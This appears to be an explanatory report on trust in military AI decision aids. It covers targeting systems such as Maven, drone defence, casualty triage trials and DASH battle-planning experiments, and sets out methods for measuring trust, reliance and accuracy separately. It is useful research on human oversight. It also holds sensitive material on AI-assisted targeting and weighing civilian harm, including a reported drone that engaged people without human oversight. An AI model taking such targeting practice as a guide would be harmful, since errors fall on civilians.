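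In one famous exception, an officer correctly overrode the system. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the US had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds, and did not report the alert as a confirmed attack. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches. Petrov's decision shows the value of knowing something the system does not take into account. It is little evidence that distrust is valuable in general, because an officer who dismissed every alert would also have been right that night, but would have dismissed a real attack too.

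Lists of incidents also tend to mix different kinds of failure. Mackiewicz counts seven incidents as cases in which automation or AI-assisted targeting contributed to civilian harm, and treats them as evidence of what happens when people trust automated tools beyond their tested reliability. One is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which Mackiewicz attributes to wrong coordinates. Another is a drone in Libya that reportedly engaged people without human oversight. If so, there was no operator to trust a recommendation too much.

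Incidents can still show that a type of failure is possible and how it happens. Minab suggests that an experiment on analysts should include out-of-date intelligence as well as misidentified images, and the Vincennes suggests adding correct data that people may misread.

### The case for building trust

Many people in and around armed forces want personnel to trust AI more. At the Air Force's main industry conference in September 2026, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus, argued that an airman's trust in a system is crucial when a drone attack leaves only seconds to respond (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). He wants people to approve each action at first and eventually to start the process and step outside it. His position gives him a commercial interest in airmen's trust.

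In July, Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, said "Let the AI do it", as quoted in *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026). He also said that month that simulations and exercises would be key to increasing operators' trust in the uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted ones.

The argument is strong where the AI is better than the person, because following it more often then raises team accuracy, and even an accurate system gives no protection if its operators refuse to use it. Speed can matter even more than accuracy. If 20 drones arrive within a minute and an operator needs six seconds to check each one, ten will go unchecked.

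American officials can also point to how much these systems already do. In *Written Statement for the Record*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Stanley (2026), says that Maven and a related data platform enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks and cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. Stanley told a House subcommittee that this way of fighting was already known to work and that the question now was how to extend it to more than three million users.

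Those figures measure speed and use. The statement does not report what share of strikes hit the intended kind of target, so it cannot show that decisions improved. The case for trust also depends on the conditions. Operators defending an empty stretch of desert against drones can reasonably approve engagements quickly, but doing the same near a civilian airport could lead to a repeat of the Patriot shootdowns.

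### The case for justified confidence

The other aim is for people to trust a system only as far as the evidence about its performance justifies. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called this "justified confidence" in its 2021 final report. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy takes a similar approach. The US launched it in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias.

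Draft texts from the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures against automation bias, but those talks may not cover software that only recommends a target. A separate UN process deals with military AI more broadly. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for that process's June 2026 meetings, the campaign group Human Rights Watch warned that armed forces were rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians.

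Witnesses at a congressional human rights hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several research institutions. Their concern fits the reports about Lavender, where a person approved each name but may have had no time to find a mistake.

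The best argument for justified confidence is that it gives personnel a reason to follow a good system more and a bad one less, whereas a campaign to raise trust could increase reliance on both. It also makes trust depend on the task. A planner could rely on Maven to combine data quickly without relying on it to detect old data.

The weakness of a policy that demands justified confidence is that nobody may know how to produce it. Attempts to train clinicians out of automation bias had achieved little by 2017, and a warning about wrong labels may have led Australian cadets to ignore correct ones too. Evidence about performance is also slow to collect and can go out of date when the enemy changes tactics. A force that waits for complete evidence may leave its troops without a system that would have saved lives.

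### What each aim means for training and procurement

The two aims overlap. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023), written by a US Air Force colonel, a US Navy commander and a policy researcher, argues for both. It recommends that recruits work with AI early to gain confidence in it, and that operators learn its limits and their own tendency to take more risks with technology they think is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front.

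A training programme that aims only for trust would have people practise repeatedly with a system that works, and its measure of success would be whether they used it willingly. Training for justified confidence would include planted errors, show people afterwards which advice was wrong, and count how often they followed right and wrong advice. West Point cadets did well at rejecting wrong advice, but nobody has shown that their training was the reason. Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026) reports that the Air Force now plans a baseline of AI literacy for all personnel, and that those in AI roles will have to prove their skills instead of just completing a course. The plan could build trust alone or justified confidence, depending on whether the skills include recognising when the AI is wrong.

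Christianson and colleagues also propose introducing AI in stages and monitoring operators as well as software, much as air forces continually evaluate aircrew. They cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight-control software acted on faulty sensor data and contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. In their account, Boeing trusted the software too much and the regulator trusted Boeing too much. The pilots had struggled against the software, so making them more sceptical would not have addressed the misplaced trust. The people who buy and certify a system also need good reason to trust it.

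A buyer who wants justified confidence in a system needs error rates for the conditions in which the force will fight, and results from tests with the force's own operators. Such tests are feasible, since the Air Force has already run trials comparing plans made with and without AI tools. A smooth interface, a convincing demonstration and high rates of use matter more to a buyer who mainly wants personnel to trust the system. The contract should also list what the software does not check, and the supplier should give users that list. At Minab, Palantir's understanding of Maven's role differed from that of some of the people using it, and people familiar with the company's contracts said such differences are not unusual.

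American rules have so far focused on autonomous weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House version of the annual defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including planning and target development. Such guidelines would cover a system like Maven even if a person approved every strike.

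## How to measure trust and accuracy separately

A force that wants its operators to trust a system for good reason has to measure how much they trust it, what they do with its advice, and how often their final decisions are right. Measuring only one or two of these can mislead. In 2020, US soldiers in Colorado held live-fire gunnery exercises that paired crewed vehicles with armed robotic ones. Brewer, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* that crews often achieved qualifying scores while reporting low to moderate trust. But the soldiers had chosen to do many tasks by hand. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have credited the technology with them, and one who also saw the trust ratings, but not the manual work, might have concluded that trust made no difference.

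### Trust questionnaires

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a questionnaire on trust in automation, which researchers now use more than any other to measure trust in AI. People rate 12 statements about a system, such as "the system is dependable", from 1 to 7. Seven express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues found an almost perfect negative correlation between the two sets of ratings (−0.95 to −0.96), so they treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Some later researchers have therefore reversed the distrust ratings and averaged all 12 into a single score.

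*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested a trust questionnaire for AI by showing 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving vehicle that behaved in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way. The questionnaire distinguished the two kinds of behaviour well, with trust averaging 4.57 for the trustworthy chatbot and 2.00 for the untrustworthy one. However, the correlation between trust and distrust was only −0.70, and a statistical model that separated them fitted the answers better than one that combined them. The paper therefore recommends reporting separate trust and distrust scores, and strongly advises against a single total.

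A single score combining trust and distrust can hide large differences between users. Suppose an analyst who has just received a classifier rates both trust and distrust at 2, having no reason for either. Another analyst, who has seen it work well by day and fail at night, rates trust at 4 and distrust at 4.8. Both get a combined score of about 3.7, although the first analyst needs information about the classifier and the second already has some.

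The National Academies committee also wants researchers to measure distrust separately. It notes that someone may distrust a system because it performs badly or because they suspect that an enemy has hacked it. Lower error rates would address only the first concern.

The evidence for two separate scales is good but not conclusive. The two-part model still missed one of Scharowski and colleagues' standards of fit. People may also respond differently to negatively worded statements, which could separate the ratings even if trust and distrust were one attitude. The participants only watched videos, so the study does not show that either score predicts how well people use advice.

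A trust questionnaire measures a general attitude, but an analyst has to judge one recommendation at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should, and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show this.

### Switch rate, weight of advice and delegation

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. But it also includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the advice.

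The switch rate avoids this problem by counting changed answers, but researchers calculate it in two ways. Raees and Papangelis define it as a share of all decisions, while *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as a share of the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. If analysts make 1,000 decisions, initially disagree with the AI in 380 of them, and change their answer in 190 of those 380, their switch rate is 19 per cent by the first definition and 50 per cent by the second. The formula for team accuracy uses the second definition.

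The weight of advice suits numerical estimates because it measures how far people move. It can also show the influence of advice that confirms an existing view. Suppose an analyst is 60 per cent sure that a vehicle is military, the classifier gives a probability of 95 per cent, and the analyst moves to 90. The label has not changed, so the switch rate does not capture the effect, but the weight of advice is 30/35, or about 0.86. The measure becomes erratic when the initial estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 58, receives advice of 60 and ends at 63 has a weight of 2.5 after moving only five points.

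Delegation means handing over the decision, often before seeing the AI's answer. It is a natural measure of trust in systems that will act on their own. But one choice to delegate can cover many cases, so it may not show whether the person can tell good recommendations from bad. People also delegate because they are tired or busy. Humr and Canan used a rating of how willing someone would be to delegate, which is further removed from behaviour because the person has not handed anything over.

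### Gaze and brain signals

Questionnaires interrupt people, so researchers have looked for signs of trust that they can record while people work, such as how often a person looks at the automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people worked with an automated monitoring system. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less often. Trust in how the system worked, or in its purpose, showed no such relationship.

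An operator may also look away from a system because another task is urgent. Gaze therefore measures checking more directly than it measures trust. It can still show whether an analyst who accepted a wrong label had looked at the vehicle, but not whether the analyst noticed what was wrong.

Brain signals are harder to interpret. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 19 two-student teams worked with an artificial agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. The students wore sensors that use infrared light to detect changes in blood oxygen in the outer brain. The researchers found it feasible to use data from the 15 seconds before a decision to predict whether a student would trust the agent.

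They predicted a decision, which is closer to reliance than to an attitude. Some of the brain areas involved also respond to mental effort, so a signal may reflect hard thinking rather than distrust of the agent. A force would have to check any such signal against questionnaires and decisions before using it, and would still need to measure how accurate those decisions were.

### When researchers define trust as reliance

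The National Academies committee found that many performance studies treat trust as reliance or compliance. It objected that this narrows the study of trust to whether people accept advice. This approach leaves out how trust develops over many interactions and how it affects cooperation, such as whether a team member gives up something to help another.

Using the switch rate as the measure of trust also makes the trust-accuracy paradox impossible to test. A report that "trust rose but accuracy did not" then means only that people switched more often without becoming more accurate. The team-accuracy formula predicts this result whenever the person and the AI are equally accurate and the person switches indiscriminately.

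The sonar operators' self-reported trust fell overnight. Researchers who inferred trust from how often the operators rejected correct cues would also have missed this fall.

### A design that keeps them apart

In a sound experiment, researchers ask participants about trust after they have practised with the system but before the scored cases begin. Several of the experiments described earlier measured trust only at the end, when following the AI might already have affected the answers. Asking again at the end, before participants learn their scores, shows how using the system changed their trust. Asking after every case is riskier because merely judging an AI's advice can raise trust, as Humr and Canan found.

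In each case, the participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. The first answer shows whether the advice changed anything. Guo and colleagues explain that it also lets researchers compare the team with the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two.

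People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend their first answer, and many real systems show advice immediately. A second group, chosen at random, should therefore see the advice from the start. A third group should work without the AI to give a fairer measure of how accurate people are on their own, because people who expect advice may put less effort into their first answers.

The AI must also be wrong often enough for researchers to see how people respond to its errors. Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, an analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 images, the classifier makes about five errors, and the analyst's first answer is right in about four of those cases. Only those four can show whether the analyst abandons a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. Estimating how often analysts do this to within 10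 percentage points takes about 100 such cases, or about 25 analysts labelling 100 images each. The study needs more analysts if they differ greatly.

Researchers could save time by making the AI wrong in half the cases, as the West Point study did, but participants would then be using a much less trustworthy system. The errors should also be ones the real classifier makes. Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated AI, and invented errors may fall on images people find easy. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, but a force needs results from the operators who will use the system.

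This design measures trust and accuracy but does not show whether trust affects accuracy. To vary trust without changing the AI, researchers could give a random half of the participants true accounts of trials in which the classifier did well, and the other half true accounts of trials in which it did badly. If the first group trusted the classifier more but made no more correct decisions, the added trust had not improved accuracy. The accounts must not reveal when the classifier tends to fail, or the groups would differ in knowledge as well as trust.

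It also helps to ask participants how many cases they think they got right. *Knowing About Knowing* subtracts the actual number from this estimate, so a positive result means a person overrates their own performance. Two analysts who trust a classifier equally may use it differently because one of them is overconfident in their own judgment.

### Error rates and their denominators

In this invented example, two groups of ten analysts label the same 100 vehicles as military or civilian, which gives 1,000 decisions per group. Both groups rate their trust in the AI classifier at 5.2 out of 7, before and after the task. In each group, the analysts' first answers are right in 700 cases and the classifier is right in 800.

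The analysts keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The analysts and the AI are both right in 560 cases and both wrong in 60. They disagree in the other 380, of which the AI is right in 240 and the analysts in 140.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Switched when the AI was right | 162 of 240 | 120 of 240 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 28 of 140 | 70 of 140 |
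| Switched in total | 190 of 380 | 190 of 380 |
| Correct final decisions | 834 of 1,000 | 750 of 1,000 |

Three formulas describe how each group used the advice:

- rate of following right advice = switches to right advice / disagreements in which the AI was right
- rate of following wrong advice = switches to wrong advice / disagreements in which the AI was wrong
- discrimination = rate of following right advice − rate of following wrong advice

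Group A followed right advice 67.5 per cent of the time and wrong advice 20 per cent of the time, so its discrimination was 47.5 percentage points. Group B followed both 50 per cent of the time, so its discrimination was zero. The groups reported the same trust and switched equally often, yet group A was right 83.4 per cent of the time and group B 75 per cent. Group A did better than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time, and group B did worse.

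Researchers get a different result if they divide by all of the AI's recommendations instead of only the disagreements. Group B's final answers matched 680 of the 800 right recommendations (85 per cent) and 130 of the 200 wrong ones (65 per cent). With this 20-point gap, the analysts would seem able to tell right advice from wrong, although they switched in half of their disagreements with the AI whether it was right or wrong. The gap comes from their first answers, which already agreed with most of the right advice.

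Dividing Group A's 28 switches to wrong advice by all 1,000 decisions would also understate the rate, giving 2.8 per cent instead of 20. The West Point figures contain a similar understatement. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the percentages.

Some researchers combine the two rates into one number. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, which gives about 3.4 for group A. But an analyst who followed 2 per cent of right advice and 0.5 per cent of wrong advice would score 4, despite hardly using the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* uses accuracy when the analyst and the AI initially disagree, which is 72 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B. This is easier to interpret, but it does not show whether a low score comes from switching too much or too little.

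### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people tell right advice from wrong and how willing they are to switch to the advised answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to advice that conflicts with a person's first answer. In this model, right advice seems more convincing on average, but some wrong advice seems more convincing than some right advice. The person switches whenever the advice seems convincing enough to pass a threshold.

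If H is the rate of following right advice and F is the rate of following wrong advice, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, about 84 per cent gives 1, and about 16 per cent gives −1. A sensitivity of 0 means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A positive bias means the person is reluctant to switch, and a negative bias means they are ready to switch. Group A has a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a bias of about 0.2, while group B scores 0 on both.

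Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and criminal rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a bias of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to switch. Their final answers were right in about 52 per cent of the disagreements, but would have been right in about 62 per cent if they had always switched.

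The formulas need plenty of data. If an analyst sees only four wrong recommendations and follows none of them, F is 0 and the sensitivity is infinite, a result that reflects the small number of cases more than the analyst's ability. Researchers can adjust for this or pool data from several analysts, although pooling hides differences between them.

People working separately from the AI may do better than people receiving its advice. Berger and colleagues used the same datasets to test an arrangement in which a person and the AI answer independently. If the two disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people advice, because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate. It also needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.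 Whether a force should prefer it depends on the consequences of the AI's errors.

### Base rates and unequal costs

Team accuracy counts every error equally, so it can hide the errors that matter most. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to classify simulated vessels without AI help as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They were right about 81 per cent of the time. They correctly classified 96 to 98 per cent of the friendly vessels, depending on the scenario, but only 60 to 75 per cent of the suspect ones. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right 90 to 96 per cent of the time.

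When participants missed a suspect vessel, they mostly labelled it uncertain and rarely friendly. That mistake may be reasonable if someone then takes a second look, but dangerous otherwise. An overall score of 81 per cent does not show which mistakes participants made or how dangerous they were.

Which team is best can depend on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose two teams each label 1,000 vehicles, 100 enemy and 900 civilian.

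| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicles missed | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian vehicles labelled as enemy | 60 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 95% |
| Total cost if striking a civilian is 10 times worse than missing an enemy | 610 | 140 |
| Total cost if missing an enemy is 10 times worse than striking a civilian | 160 | 410 |

Team Y is more accurate, and it is better when a false label could lead to a strike on a civilian. Team X is better if the labels only decide which vehicles a second analyst will examine, because a false alarm then wastes a few minutes, while a missed launcher could lead to deaths. A team that labelled every vehicle civilian would still be 90 per cent accurate, because only one vehicle in ten is an enemy vehicle.

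Costs also change when an analyst should follow the AI. If striking a civilian is K times worse than missing an enemy, the analyst should label a vehicle as enemy only when:

probability that it is an enemy > K / (K + 1)

If the two errors are equally harmful (K = 1), the threshold is 50 per cent. If K is 10, it is about 91 per cent, and an analyst who applies it will reject an "enemy" label that has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. The label will be correct in four out of five such cases, and the experiment will record each of those four as a rejection of correct advice, even though the analyst was right to be cautious in all five. Researchers who count these rejections as algorithm aversion would be treating good judgement as a fault.

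Signal detection theory gives the same rule in terms of evidence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) derives the best threshold for a person working alone from the payoffs of each outcome. In the example, civilians are nine times as common as enemies and K is 10. To meet the threshold, what the analyst sees must be at least 9 × 10 = 90 times as likely for an enemy vehicle as for a civilian one.

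*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best threshold changes once a system gives its own classification. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and 10 per cent of civilian ones, and its errors are independent of the analyst's. A flag makes the odds that a vehicle is an enemy nine times higher, so the analyst's own evidence needs a likelihood ratio of only 10. If the classifier does not flag the vehicle, the required ratio rises to 810. A good analyst should therefore require much less evidence when there is a flag than when there isn't, but still require some.

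*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measuring accuracy and reliance does not reveal whether an interface changes how much evidence people require before making a decision. For example, two displays could produce the same number of correct labels while one leads analysts to call more civilian vehicles hostile.

The share of enemies in a test also affects how often a classifier's flags are right, as with the rocket-launcher detector described earlier. If half of the test vehicles are enemies, 90 per cent of the flags are right. If only 1 per cent of vehicles in the field are enemies, about one flag in 12 is right. Operators who learned to trust the flags on the test set would then trust them far too much.

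Commanders, lawyers and the public may disagree about the value of K, and some people will object to putting any number on a civilian's life. Without settling this, researchers can report missed enemies and misidentified civilians separately, and show which team or system performs best under several values of K.

### Triage without a right answer

Some military decisions have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers cannot calculate team accuracy in the usual way. In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton on one such task, deciding which casualties medics should treat first. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme that investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-risk decisions to an AI that shares their priorities.

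Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in which participants responded to casualty scenarios, first at a desk and then in virtual reality. Their responses gave the researchers a record of their priorities, such as whether they would treat an attacker or a victim first, and whether they would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. The AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate to them. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

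Hiding the AI's identity was a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because it kept people's general attitudes to AI out of their answers. But medics in the field would know they were delegating to software and might respond differently. Dstl's account describes what the trials measured but gives no results.

Even clear results could not show that delegation improved the decisions. If medics delegate more to an AI that shares their priorities, this shows that they prefer decisions like their own. A medic who favours casualties from a similar background may like an AI that does the same, but that does not make the preference fair. Dstl hopes that more confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups faster and save lives. To test that, researchers would have to measure things that have right answers, such as how long casualties waited and whether the AI overlooked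 a treatable injury.

### Battle plans in DASH 3

Battle plans raise a similar problem, which raters can partly solve. In the autumn of 2025, the US Air Force held DASH 3, the third in a series of experiments on human-machine teaming. Six companies and one Air Force team brought AI tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled ship. According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans people produced. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, while the AI tools took less than a minute.

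The Air Force rated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account names the raters, defines "viable" or says whether the raters knew which plans came from software. If they knew, their expectations of the software might have affected their ratings. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance.

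Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately had participants solve unfamiliar problems in an hour, in a stressful environment. Most participants had worked mainly in air operations, and the data only approximated what they used in their jobs. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the developers of the best tool had converted theirs into a form the tool could process easily. The 48 per cent therefore comes from people working outside their normal training and is probably lower than they would achieve on familiar tasks.

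The accounts also give no score for people and AI working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. That score could be higher than 97 per cent if planners caught the remaining errors, or lower if they replaced good plans with worse ones. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform" people or machines working independently. The pooled experiments described earlier give reason to doubt her forecast, since people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

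DVIDS also reports that trust in the AI rose steadily during the experiment. Its evidence is the account of one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first and said that seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions" had increased her trust. The report gives no trust scores, so readers cannot compare the rise in trust with the quality of the plans that people approved.

The previous experiment, DASH 2, came closer to the right comparison. Its final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools on speed, quantity and quality, according to Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy*. The published results mostly concern speed and quantity. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans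 would have worked. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports that the software's error rate was similar to people's in early findings.

Later experiments have also produced data on speed and workload. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-up, and Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a later event. Both measures are useful, but neither is a measure of accuracy, since a crew can choose a bad plan quickly and with little effort.

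As with vehicle labels, the team's result depends on discrimination, which here means the commander's ability to tell viable plans from unworkable ones. The share of viable plans also matters, but the commander carries out only one. If 48 per cent of plans are viable and staff produce three independent ones, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one is viable. A commander who can recognise a viable plan will usually find one, but a commander who chooses at random will pick an unworkable plan 52 per cent of the time.

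A stronger trial would have people plan alone, the AI plan alone, and people plan with the AI, all on the same problems. At least two experts would then rate every plan without knowing its source. The trial should also report how far the raters agreed beyond chance, because raw agreement can be high even when the ratings are random. Two raters who each approved 97 per cent of plans at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time.

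Researchers can also plant clear errors in the AI's plans, even when the planning task has no single right answer. They could give a tanker too little fuel to return, or send an aircraft to a runway that is closed in the scenario. Counting how many faulty plans people approve and how many sound plans they reject gives the same two error rates as for vehicle labels. If participants also rate their trust in the AI before they start, researchers can see whether those who trust it more approve more of its sound plans, more of its faulty ones, or both.
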